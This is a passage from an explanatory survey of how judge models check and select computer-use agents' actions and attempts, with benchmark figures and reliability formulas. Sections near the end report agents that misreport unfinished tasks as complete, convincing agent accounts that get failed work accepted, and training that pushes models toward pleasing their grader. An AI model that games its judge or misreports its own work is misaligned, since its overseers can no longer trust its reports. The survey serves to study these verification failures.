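This checking slows the agent down. In a test with Qwen on web tasks, the average step took 8.2 seconds without the critic and 17.4 seconds with it. Over 318 steps, that would add about 49 minutes. Scoring two candidates took 32 to 42 seconds per step. The delay would make moving targets, like the pop-up advertisement on OSWorld 2.0, harder to click.

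### When every candidate follows the wrong plan

The candidates at each step all come from the same model with the same record, so they tend to continue the agent's existing plan. If the agent has misread the request and none of its eight candidates is a question to the user, the judge can't select one.

The judge can still change the plan if at least one candidate departs from it. In a software task that Bhandari and colleagues describe, a test failed, and Qwen dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes in all eight candidates. Five candidates would have rechecked parts that already worked, but the other three would have looked into the failing code. The judge picked one of those three, and the agent eventually passed the task. Without a judge, it had failed in three of four attempts.

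A judge that looks for progress can also make a wrong plan harder to abandon. In one of the tasks that Kang and colleagues used, the written rule contradicted the worked example. Some candidate actions would have investigated the contradiction, but the judge chose one that rewrote the program based on a guess. Its stated reason was that a concrete fix was progress and more investigation was not. The guess was wrong, and the program failed one of its 12 tests.

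Judges can make an agent fail a task that it does reliably without them. Qwen passed all four unaided attempts at merging three sources of user data. When Kimi-K3 was the judge, most of Qwen's candidates were scripts that used the right labels, but Kimi-K3 chose one with the wrong labels because it would also run the script immediately. Kimi-K3 later approved the final submission because the agent's own check had passed, but that check used the same wrong labels.

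### Predicting what an action will do

Choosing would be easier if the judge could first see what each action did. A harness could save the computer's state, try each candidate and restore the saved state afterwards, but Zainullina and colleagues explain why this is difficult even in the isolated containers that programming agents use. Restoring a saved container can break its background processes. Repeating the earlier actions in a fresh container takes time and may lead to a different state. The judge therefore has to predict what each action will do.

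Many of the mistakes judges still make are about what a command would do or whether it could run. Kang and colleagues had another model review cases where their trained judge disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it classed 1,810 of them as clear errors by the trained judge. About two-thirds of those errors were of this kind.

In one example, the agent had to leave a web server running on port 9090. One candidate was a script to stop every process with "9090" in its command line and then start the server. But the script's own command line contained "9090", so it could have stopped itself before starting the server. The trained judge gave this script 7 points and the alternative 5, while Sol gave the script 2 and the alternative 9.

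The trained judge's first choice also matched Sol's less often as attempts went on, in 68% of cases in the first four steps but 54% between steps 17 and 32. If Sol is usually right, the judge is less reliable later in a long task, when a mistake can waste the most work.

One response is to train a model specifically to predict the effects of actions. The model in *Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether an action will make progress, gather useful information or do neither. The researchers argue that predicting the computer's exact output is a mistake, because search results and test output depend on details unavailable to the model, and the real tool will supply the output anyway. If the model predicts that an action will do neither, it rewrites both the action and the reasoning behind it, because a false assumption left in the record would mislead the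 agent later.

The test of these predictions covered 3,000 decisions from web search, terminal work and programming. The new model scored 70.5% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives the three labels equal weight, compared with 59.9% for the best general-purpose model. The new model did worst on web search, at 60.9%.

Rewriting actions also raised three agents' average scores across six benchmarks by 3.2 to 6.7 points over the best alternative tested. The alternatives included choosing among three actions at each step and choosing among three whole attempts. The larger gains may partly reflect help from a stronger model, since those agents had 4 and 9 billion parameters and the model rewriting their actions had 35 billion. The 3.2-point gain is more informative because that agent and the rewriting model started from the same 35-billion-parameter model, but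 the rewriting model had learned from corrections by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. None of the benchmarks involved operating a desktop.

Sun and colleagues then trained the 35-billion-parameter agent on successful attempts that included the rewritten actions. It scored 2.2 to 2.6 points higher than after similar training on its own successful attempts, and it no longer needed the second model while working.

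## Choosing among finished attempts

When an agent has chosen a bad plan, most of the actions it proposes at the next step will continue that plan. Restarting the task gives it a chance to choose a different one. The harness can run several complete attempts on separate copies of the computer and keep only the result that a judge rates best. WebGPT did this with answers to questions, and later systems do it with desktop tasks.

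If the harness can't copy the computer, a model can simulate the attempts instead. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), GPT-5.4's success rate on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, was 52.3% with one simulated attempt and 65.3% when the harness chose among 16. (A later section deals with copying and resetting, and with the cost of extra attempts.)

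### Behavior Judge, step by step

A desktop attempt can run to 100 screenshots, most of which have no bearing on whether the task succeeded. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, describe Behavior Judge, a system from the company Simular that shortens the attempts before comparing them:

1. An agent called Agent S3 makes several attempts at the task, each from the same starting state on its own virtual machine.
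2. For every action, a model looks at the screenshots from before and after it and writes down what changed. The harness waits three seconds before the second screenshot, in case the screen is slow to respond.
3. The harness joins these notes into an account of the attempt and adds the first and last screenshots.
4. A judge reads all the accounts together and answers a multiple-choice question about which attempt best meets the user's request.

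For clicks and drags, the harness also marks the pointer's position on the first screenshot and enlarges the area around it in the second. This helps catch cases where the agent treats the file as saved even though its click missed the Save button. In the spreadsheet example, the account of one attempt would end with the format box still open, while the account of a better attempt would end with it closed.

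Requiring the judge to cite the notes in its reasoning raised the success rate by about one percentage point. Comparing the accounts two at a time, with each winner compared to the next account, did no better than asking the judge to choose among all of them in one multiple-choice question, and it took longer.

Some of the judge's instructions seem written for OSWorld. For example, they require the agent to close Chrome's settings tab so that changes take effect, and to preserve a spreadsheet's layout. Such rules may help less on other kinds of work.

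### Results on desktops and phones

The table shows the average success rate of single attempts and the success rate of the attempts that the judge chose:

| Benchmark and agent's model | Attempts per task | Single attempt | Chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, GPT-5 Mini | 10 | 49.8% | 60.2% |
| OSWorld, GPT-5 | 10 | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| OSWorld, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 from each | 64.3% | 72.6% |
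| WindowsAgentArena, GPT-5 | 3 | 50.2% | 56.6% |
| AndroidWorld, GPT-5 | 3 | 68.1% | 71.6% |

The 64.3% is the average of GPT-5's 62.6% and the 66.0% that Yutori lists for Opus 4.5 in the same harness. The gain is about ten of 154 tasks on Windows and four of 116 on Android, so the Android result could easily be luck.

GPT-5 judged its own attempts in the second row, so a model can improve by choosing among its own results. The case for selection is weaker for GPT-5 Mini, because even when GPT-5 chose among ten of the smaller model's attempts, the chosen attempt succeeded less often than a single attempt by GPT-5.

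The mixture scored 72.6% on OSWorld and people scored 72.36%, a difference of less than one task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues describe this as surpassing human performance, but the agents had ten attempts.

Before Behavior Judge, the best result in the study's comparison was 63.4%, from GTA1, which chooses among candidate actions at each step. A single attempt by Agent S3 does almost as well, so Behavior Judge's lead comes from choosing among attempts. The study didn't test Agent S3 with a choice among actions at each step, so it doesn't prove that choosing among whole attempts is better.

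Newer models score higher on a single attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in March 2026, nearly matching the ten-attempt mixture from three months earlier. By August, the best single-attempt score was 90.2%. Only the two Behavior Judge entries on Yutori's list used several attempts per task, so we can't tell from it how much selection would raise the newer models' scores.

### Comparing attempts or rating them separately

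WebJudge, an existing judge for web agents, rates each attempt without seeing the others and agrees with people 85% of the time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues adapted it to rate desktop attempts from 1 to 5, keep the one with the highest rating and break ties at random. Choosing among ten GPT-5 Mini attempts, it reached 50.4%, barely above the 49.8% average for single attempts and far below Behavior Judge's 60.2%. It did slightly better with around four attempts.

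Ties are a likely reason. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary judge gave two attempts at a terminal task the same score in 27% of comparisons. In one task, the agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. The successful attempt checked the new results against the old ones on the original database, while the failed attempt checked only on a database the agent had created itself. The judge mentioned this difference in its reasoning but treated it as minor, and gave both attempts the same score in 88 of 100 trials.

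The researchers address this by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and a 40% probability to a score of 5, the attempt receives 4.4. With a 20-point scale, this method removed the ties and picked the right attempt in 77 of the 100 trials. With ties broken at random, the ordinary judge would have been right in about 56.

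Behavior Judge compares the attempts directly instead of scoring them, which seems to explain more than half of its advantage over WebJudge. It reached 56.0% when it compared the ten attempts using screenshots alone, although it had room for only about five screenshots from each attempt. It reached 56.8% with captions for individual screenshots, 55.0% with short summaries of each attempt, and 60.2% with the accounts of what each action changed.

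*Agent Alpha* (2026) found a similar advantage for comparison in a system that searches over possible actions. Replacing its comparisons with separate ratings lowered GPT-5 Mini's success rate from 64.3% to 58.0%.

### What a perfect judge would add

A judge can affect the result only on mixed tasks, where some of the ten attempts succeed and others fail. For GPT-5, 159 of the 361 tasks were mixed, and the judge chose a successful attempt on 78.4% of them, or about 124. The judge's overall score of 69.9% corresponds to about 252 tasks. The other 128 or so successes must therefore be tasks the agent solved in all ten attempts, which leaves about 74 that it solved in none.

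| Results of the ten attempts | Tasks | Solved by a random attempt | Solved with Behavior Judge | Solved with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All successful | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Mixed | 159 | 98 | 124 | 159 |
| All failed | 74 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 361 | 226 (62.6%) | 252 (69.9%) | 287 (79%) |

On a mixed task, a random choice would have been right about 62% of the time. The judge raised this to 78%, a bit less than half of the possible improvement. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found almost the same share in their later study of repeated runs.

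The researchers inspected the 35 mixed tasks on which the judge had apparently chosen wrongly. In 23 of them, they considered the chosen attempt acceptable and the checker too strict. Counting those choices as correct would raise the judge's accuracy on mixed tasks to 92.8%. But they inspected only the choices the checker had rejected. A fair correction would also require looking for failed attempts the checker had accepted and regrading the attempts the judge didn't choose.

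Eight of the 12 remaining errors came from the written accounts. In one, the model missed a minus sign and recorded a photo's vibrancy setting as 17 instead of −17. In the other four, the agent changed a file with code, failed to notice that the change had worked, and went on to edit the file through the interface. Those attempts had longer accounts, which the judge preferred. (The next section deals with biases like this.)

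Pass@N is the success rate that a perfect judge would achieve by choosing among N attempts, and readers can easily mistake it for the success rate that a real judge achieves. *MolmoWeb* (2026) reports a gain of more than 20 points from running four web attempts in parallel. However, the judge that would select an attempt also decides whether it succeeded, so its mistakes can't lower the score.

### Mixing models

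Attempts by different models can raise the upper limit, because the models fail on different tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested mixtures with a total of four attempts per task:

| Models | Chosen attempt succeeded | At least one attempt succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini | 64.9% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.6% | 79.1% |
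| GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 | 68.4% | 80.5% |

Two attempts each from GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 included a success on as many tasks as ten attempts from GPT-5 alone. Using all four models raised that number slightly, but the attempts the judge chose succeeded less often than with Opus alone. A weaker model occasionally solves a task that the others can't, but it also adds failed attempts that the judge might choose.

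Differences of a point or two in these results may be noise, because another comparison in the same paper reports 68.0% instead of 66.5% for what appears to be the same test of four GPT-5 attempts.

### How strong the judge needs to be

Choosing among attempts works better with a stronger judge. Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model, succeeded in 33.3% of single attempts. Choosing among ten attempts raised this to 40.9% when the same model wrote the accounts and picked the winner, and to 51.5% when GPT-5 did both. Using GPT-5 only to pick the winner gave 49.4%, and using it only to write the accounts gave 44.7%, so the stronger model helped more with picking the winner than with writing the accounts.

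But the judge can also be weaker than the agent. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much older model, choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Success rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, or about three more tasks out of 89. The judge scored each attempt on how well it met the requirements, whether its output had the right format, and whether its logs contained errors. It repeated each evaluation eight times and averaged the scores. In a separate test, increasing the number of evaluations from one to 16 raised its accuracy on pairs of attempts only from 74.7% to 77.5%, partly because it tended to repeat its mistakes on hard cases.

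Comparing every pair would be slow with many attempts. The method arranges the attempts in a random circle and compares each one with its neighbours, so that each appears once in the first position and once in the second. This cancels out any preference for the first or second position. It then compares every attempt with the few that did best. With 20 attempts and a top three, for example, the two rounds together take 74 comparisons instead of 190.

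Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, trained Scout, a small judge with 4 billion parameters, on attempts in which people had marked every step as correct or incorrect. Using Scout to choose among attempts raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 81.8% to 90.2%, a much larger gain than Gemini's, apparently from the same collection of attempts.

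Part of Scout's training data came from Terminal-Bench, however, so it may have been trained on other attempts at the same tasks. On BixBench, a set of biology data analyses that were not in its training data, choosing among 16 attempts raised success only from 50.1% to 53.2%. This smaller gain seems a better guide to how well such a judge would do on a user's own work.

Apart from Scout's result on Terminal-Bench, the judges for which a perfect-judge figure is available achieved between a quarter and a half of the possible gain:

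| Test | Single attempt | Chosen attempt | Perfect judge | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, ten attempts by GPT-5 | 62.6% | 69.9% | 79% | 43% |
| OSWorld, two attempts each by GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 | 64.3% | 71.6% | 79.1% | 49% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, five attempts by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

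### From average success to success every time

These scores are averages, so they don't show how often the whole system, judge included, would succeed several times in a row. A simple model gives an idea. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, *N* the number of attempts, and *a* the chance that the judge picks a successful attempt when the results are mixed. All the attempts succeed with probability *p*^*N* and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. In the remaining cases, the result depends on the judge, so the chance of success is

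*p*^*N* + *a*(1 − *p*^*N* − (1 − *p*)^*N*).

Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time and makes five attempts at a task. All five attempts succeed in 8% of cases, all fail in 1%, and the other 91% are mixed. If a judge picks a successful attempt in 80% of the mixed cases, the chance of success rises to 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.91, or 81%. The chance of three successes in a row rises from 22% to 53%, but the agent has to make 15 attempts instead of three.

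How much selection improves reliability depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. Agents A and B from the earlier example both succeed 60% of the time, but only four of A's ten tasks are mixed, while all of B's are. With five attempts and the same judge, their results would be:

| Measure | A alone | A with selection | B alone | B with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 71% | 60% | 81% |
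| pass^3 | 45% | 59% | 22% | 53% |
| pass^10 | 40% | 43% | 0.6% | 12% |

B gains more because selection can help on all its tasks. But neither agent becomes dependable on the tasks it sometimes failed without selection. Even with selection, B fails each task about one time in five, so its user still has to check every result.

Adding more attempts doesn't solve this. As *N* grows, almost every task becomes mixed, and the chance of success approaches *a* instead of 100%. In the example, the chance of success peaks at 81% with five attempts and then falls slightly towards 80%. To succeed 99% of the time with many attempts, an agent needs a judge that is correct about 99% of the time.

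### The assumptions behind the formula

The formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent. But the agent may misread the request the same way each time, or a website may be down during every attempt. For a given average success rate, this means fewer tasks have both successful and failed attempts, so the judge's choice affects the outcome less often. As with pass^k, the formula also has to be applied to each task separately before the results are averaged.

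A fixed value of *a* is also a simplification. If nine of ten attempts succeeded, even a random choice would be right 90% of the time, but if only one succeeded, the judge would have to find it among nine failures. Real judges should therefore do better on tasks that the agent usually solves. If the agent solves a task 90% of the time and *a* is fixed at 0.8, the formula implies that choosing among ten attempts would lower success to 87%, which would happen only if the judge did worse than chance.

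A judge's accuracy may also depend on the number of attempts. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking out the one good attempt when it was among four to seven flawed ones than when it was paired with a single flawed one. Some of this drop was inevitable, because a random choice is right half the time with two attempts and at most a fifth of the time with five or more.

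*SkillTV-Bench* (2026) provides more direct evidence by simulating selection with stored attempts at 14 tasks. The best judge raised success from 22.9% with one attempt to 45.5% with ten. A simpler version of that judge did best with five attempts and then got worse. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, success ended slightly below the single-attempt rate. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 14 tasks, but WebJudge showed a similar pattern on OSWorld.

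Cubing the success rate to get the chance of three successes assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent from one repetition to the next. If the judge always misreads the same minus sign, a task that depends on that sign will fail every time, and the other tasks will succeed more consistently than the average success rate implies.

This last assumption strongly affects what Behavior Judge's results imply. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report one chosen result per task, so pass^3 with selection can only be estimated. The estimates here assume that the 128 tasks solved in all ten attempts would always succeed and the 74 never solved would always fail. If the judge had the same 78.4% chance of being right on every mixed task, pass^3 would be about 57%. If it were always right on some mixed tasks and always wrong on the rest, pass^3 would be about 70%, the same as the average success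 rate.

In the later study of repeated runs, the same agent without selection had a pass^3 of 45.4%. Its average success rate was about five points lower than in the Behavior Judge experiments, so the two studies aren't fully comparable. Still, selection probably raised pass^3 by at least several points.

### Letting the attempts vote

The harness could also do without a judge and keep the outcome that most attempts reach. This works well for questions with a short answer. But in desktop tasks, two correct spreadsheets may differ in harmless ways, so the harness needs a way to decide which results count as the same.

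Suppose it can do that, and that all failed attempts produce the same wrong result. With five attempts, a majority vote raises a 60% chance of success to 68%, but lowers a 40% chance to 32%. With 25 attempts, the chances become 85% and 15%. Unlike a judge with fixed accuracy, voting pushes tasks towards always succeeding or always failing as the number of attempts grows. That makes the agent more consistent, but it also makes a common misreading more frequent. An agent that usually adds a comment when the user wants speaker notes would do so almost every time.

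If the failed attempts all go wrong in different ways, voting works much better, because two matching correct results are enough to win. With five attempts, each with a 60% chance of being correct, the correct result would win more than 90% of the time. Real tasks probably fall between these extremes. On the 14 tasks of *SkillTV-Bench*, majority voting did best with five attempts and got worse with more.

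### Learning from the rejected attempts

The harness usually discards the attempts the judge rejects. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead had a model compare all the attempts at a task and store lessons for later tasks. They tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the shopping tasks in WebArena, a web benchmark.

Choosing among five attempts raised success from 39.0% to 42.2% without a memory, and from 49.7% to 55.1% with one. Much of the gain with a memory came from better lessons, since success also rose to 53.0% when the attempt was chosen at random, and selection itself added only about two points.

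The model itself judged which attempts had succeeded, and it was right 72.7% of the time. In simulations, varying this accuracy between 70% and 90% hardly affected the results. Learning from a misjudged attempt may do little harm, but choosing the wrong attempt means delivering the wrong result.

### Sending the agent back to finish

A reviewer can also improve a single attempt. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) noticed that agents often declared long tasks complete before finishing them. They added a second model that reviews all the screenshots when the agent stops. If the task is unfinished, this reviewer explains what is missing and the agent continues. In the spreadsheet example, the reviewer could point out the open format box, and the agent would need only one more click.

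The reviewer doesn't see the agent's reasoning, because the researchers found that seeing it biased the reviewer's assessment. They tested the reviewer with Gemini 3 Flash on 200 long tasks, each in a different program. With a limit of 2,000 steps, the agent completed 23 tasks (11.5%) without the reviewer and 28 (14.0%) with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 completed 27.5% without a reviewer under the same limit, so switching to a better model helped far more than adding the reviewer.

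Some evidence suggests that review would help. In a wider analysis of Gemini's attempts, the agent checked its own work in 91% of the successful ones and 70% of the failed ones. This doesn't prove that checking caused the success, since an agent that is completely stuck has little to check.

Review needs only one copy of the computer, and it keeps the work already done. It can help an agent that stopped too soon, but it comes too late to stop a message from going to the wrong person. If the reviewer wrongly decides that a finished task is incomplete, the agent may spoil correct work.

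## When the judge is wrong

A judge that mistakes finished work for unfinished can lead an agent to spoil it. Most judges more often make the opposite mistake of accepting failed attempts. This limits both remedies, because the same kinds of judge choose among attempts and supply the examples and rewards for training.

### What a filter lets through

The simplest use of a judge is as a filter, which passes on only the attempts that the judge accepts. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *s* the share of successful attempts that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of failed attempts that it accepts, called its false-positive rate. The share of accepted attempts that really succeeded is

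*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For a judge that accepts 90% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones, the results are:

| Attempts that succeed | Accepted attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 90% | 98% |
| 60% | 87% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 5% | 19% |

The filter is weakest on the hardest tasks, where the user needs it most. If a developer trains an agent on attempts the judge accepted, from tasks the agent solves 20% of the time, almost half of the training examples will be failures.

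Rejecting more bad attempts helps far more than accepting more good ones. If the judge accepted every good attempt, the 53% would rise only to 56%. If it accepted 2% of bad attempts instead of 20%, the figure would rise to 92%.

The harness could also retry until the judge accepts an attempt. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined retrying with an imperfect check, as unit tests (small programs that test a piece of code) and model judges usually are. With such a check, an attempt accepted after a hundred rejections is no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first try. In the example, retrying raises success on a hard task from 20% to 53%, and more attempts cannot raise it further. On a task the agent can never do, the judge would accept at least one of ten failed attempts 89% of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

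A better agent doesn't fully solve this. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often than those from weaker models, presumably because their mistakes are less obvious. If an agent's success rate rose from 20% to 60% but the judge's false-positive rate doubled to 40%, the share of accepted attempts that were good would be 77%, instead of the 87% in the table.

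### How often judges agree with people

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built WebJudge because some earlier judges looked only at the last screenshot and others tried to read every screenshot at once. WebJudge works in three steps:

1. A model lists the key requirements in the user's request, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those above a threshold.
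3. It decides whether the attempt succeeded, using the request, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge ignores the agent's closing message, which may describe things that never happened. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, it agreed with human judgments on 85.7% of attempts by six web agents. Agreement was lowest for the two best agents, at 82.3% and 83.7%.

WebJudge's estimates of the agents' average success rates were only 3.8 percentage points off, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancelled out. WebJudge is therefore useful for comparing agents, but filtering depends on the individual verdicts, and about one in seven of those was wrong.

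The agreement rate also doesn't separate failed attempts that a judge accepts from successful ones that it rejects. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judge models on attempts at web tasks that experts had labelled. Even for the best judge, about 30% of the accepted attempts had failed.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, found that WebJudge accepted 22% of failed attempts on one set of web tasks and 40% on another. Their own judge, the Universal Verifier, accepted 1% and 8%. It writes its requirements before it sees the attempt, because otherwise it tends to adapt them to what the agent did. It then chooses the most relevant screenshots for each requirement and looks for side effects, such as an unwanted warranty in the shopping cart.

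The 1% comes from the 140 attempts that the team used while developing the verifier. The 8% comes from 106 attempts labelled by outside annotators, so it is a better guide to new work. The verifier also rejected nearly a third of the successful attempts in both sets.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, at 89.7%. On a subset of 284 hard cases, it scored 69.7% and the average judge scored 52%. About 70% of those attempts had failed, so a judge that rejected every attempt would have scored about 70%.

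The last two columns below apply the filtering formula to some of these results:

| Judge and test | Good attempts accepted | Bad attempts accepted | Accepted attempts that are good, if 60% succeed | Same, if 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge with o4-mini, 106 web attempts | 88% | 40% | 77% | 35% |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2, same attempts | 71% | 26% | 80% | 41% |
| Universal Verifier, same attempts | 69% | 8% | 93% | 68% |
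| Claude Opus 4.8, all of OSReward | 91% | 11% | 92% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, hard cases in OSReward | 70% | 30% | 78% | 37% |

The first three rows can be compared with one another, but the OSReward attempts come from different agents and tasks. With a stronger model, WebJudge rejected more of both the good and the bad attempts, so the share of good attempts among those it accepts would rise only slightly.

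Some apparent errors reflect disagreement about what counts as success. Two people who independently labelled the same OSReward attempt agreed 83.3% of the time, and annotators in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) agreed 88.4% of the time. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful and considered eight of them failures.

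Some judges do much better on their developers' own tasks. *CUA-Universe* (2026) describes a judge that selects training data. People checked 480 attempts the judge had accepted and found that 475 had succeeded fully and five partly.

### What judges overlook

In the OSReward tests, every judge's most common mistake was to accept an incomplete task as complete, probably because judges rely heavily on the agent's own account. When Sun, Cheng and colleagues removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed and accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points. Showing the judges different screenshots changed only 5 to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness.

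An agent that confidently reports success can get a failed attempt accepted. In one case, judges accepted an attempt because the agent's account was convincing, although the terminal command the task required never appeared on the screen. In another, a spreadsheet formula looked plausible but returned zero, although the source data were visibly not zero.

Long attempts are harder to judge. In a test of eight judges on the original OSWorld, the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37% for attempts of more than 16 steps. The judges saw only the last five screenshots, which often don't show whether the agent completed the earlier parts of the task. WebJudge selects which screenshots to use, and this seems to help, since its agreement with people stayed fairly high even for attempts of 80 steps.

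Judges also struggle to recognise when a task can't be done. For OSWorld-Pro, Dong's team compared GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts on individual steps with human labels, using a score that weights "yes" and "no" answers equally. The model scored 94.3 on whether a step completed a subgoal, close to the human score of 97.6, but it scored 61.9 on whether the subgoal was feasible, compared with 91.6 for people.

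People answered "not feasible" 15.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 9.7% of the time without reasoning and 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting. Training on such a judge's step-by-step ratings could teach an agent to keep trying when it should stop and tell the user.

### Why more attempts can make the choice worse

When a judge picks the highest-rated of many attempts, it may be picking its own biggest mistake. Imagine that an agent succeeds 60% of the time and fails in an obvious way 39% of the time. The other 1% of its attempts are failures that the judge rates above any real success. Choosing among *N* attempts gives the right result if at least one succeeds and none is deceptive, which has probability

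0.99^*N* − 0.39^*N*.

| Attempts | Chance that the chosen attempt succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 60% |
| 100 | 37% |

With 50 attempts, the judge is useless, even though it misjudges only one attempt in a hundred. Success falls towards zero as attempts increase, because the agent has more chances to produce something that fools the judge. In the previous section's formula, which fixed the judge's accuracy, success levelled off instead.

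Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, which they called overoptimization, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of people and trained other reward models on its ratings. They then used those models for best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. As they optimized more strongly for those models' scores, the gold-standard score first rose and then fell.

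For best-of-N, their results fit the curve

*d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the selected outputs have moved from what the original model usually produces. (It is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence.) The constant α measures the initial benefit of selection and β how quickly the reward model's errors undo it. The score peaks when *d* is α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the curve is *d*(α − β log *d*), with different constants.

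For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, so *d* is about 1.2 with ten attempts, 1.8 with 64 and 2.4 with 1,000. Each extra attempt raises *d* by less than the one before, so a good judge may be safe to use with the five or ten attempts that desktop agents usually make. A poor judge may cause problems even in that range, since results with WebJudge on OSWorld were best at about four attempts.

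Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same pattern in best-of-N sampling and avoided the fall by scoring more pessimistically, on the theory that reward models are least reliable on outputs unlike their training data.

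*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proved that best-of-N is optimal by one common measure, how often its output would win a comparison, as long as the developer chooses *N* well. That is difficult without knowing how good the judge is. The paper also proposed a version that doesn't get worse as *N* grows. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no clear rule for how the amount of rating data affects the curve, so a developer can't use that study to calculate how many ratings to buy.

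Another way to reduce the damage is to choose at random, giving higher-rated candidates better odds, so that a single overrated candidate doesn't always win. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this on models that control robots. In one test, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 48.7% to 53.0% and safety violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2%. A second test showed similar gains. Nobody seems to have tried this with desktop agents.

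### Training an agent to please its judge

Training on a judge's ratings makes an agent produce more of whatever the judge rates highly. If training raised the share of deceptive failures in the example from 1% to 5% and left the success rate at 60%, choosing among five attempts would succeed 77% of the time instead of 94%. Using the same judge for training and selection can therefore make selection less effective.

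*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) tested whether training makes a model aim to please its grader. This is hard to tell from behaviour alone. Suppose researchers teach a model that its grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and the model starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users would like them too.

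To separate these motives, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained them on invented documents in which the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. The later versions followed the grader's preferences more often. This shows that reinforcement learning can push a model toward fooling its judge, though not how often such training would lead a desktop agent to do so.

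### Blind spots that judge and agent share

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that recent models, tested on Epoch's own research work, preferred their own output to better work by people. A judge with this bias would be a poor choice for comparing an agent's attempt with a person's. But when the judge selects among attempts by a single model, the bias gives none of them an obvious advantage.

When the same model acts as agent and judge, a shared misunderstanding is a bigger problem than bias towards its own work. If the agent thinks that "add a note" means adding a comment, the judge will probably think so too and accept the wrong result, even without that bias.

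Xue and colleagues expected little self-preference from WebJudge because it mainly assesses screenshots, which no model wrote. That argument is weaker for judges that also read the agent's reasoning, given how much the text influenced the verdicts in OSReward. Still, the phone benchmark *iOSWorld* (2026) found no sign that its GPT judge favoured GPT agents. A Gemini judge passed those agents' attempts more often than the GPT judge did, by an average of 3 percentage points.

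Judges from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In OSReward, chance-corrected agreement between judges was 0.73 within a model family and 0.71 across families. A majority vote among the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. At least one of the judges was right on 99% of attempts, but there is no way to tell from a vote which one to trust.

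If three judges made independent errors and each accepted 20% of failures, a majority would accept only 10%. But some failures look convincing to all of them. If each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a particular failure, a majority of three will accept it 65% of the time and a majority of 11 will accept it 75% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that adding judges makes a wrong acceptance more likely in such cases.

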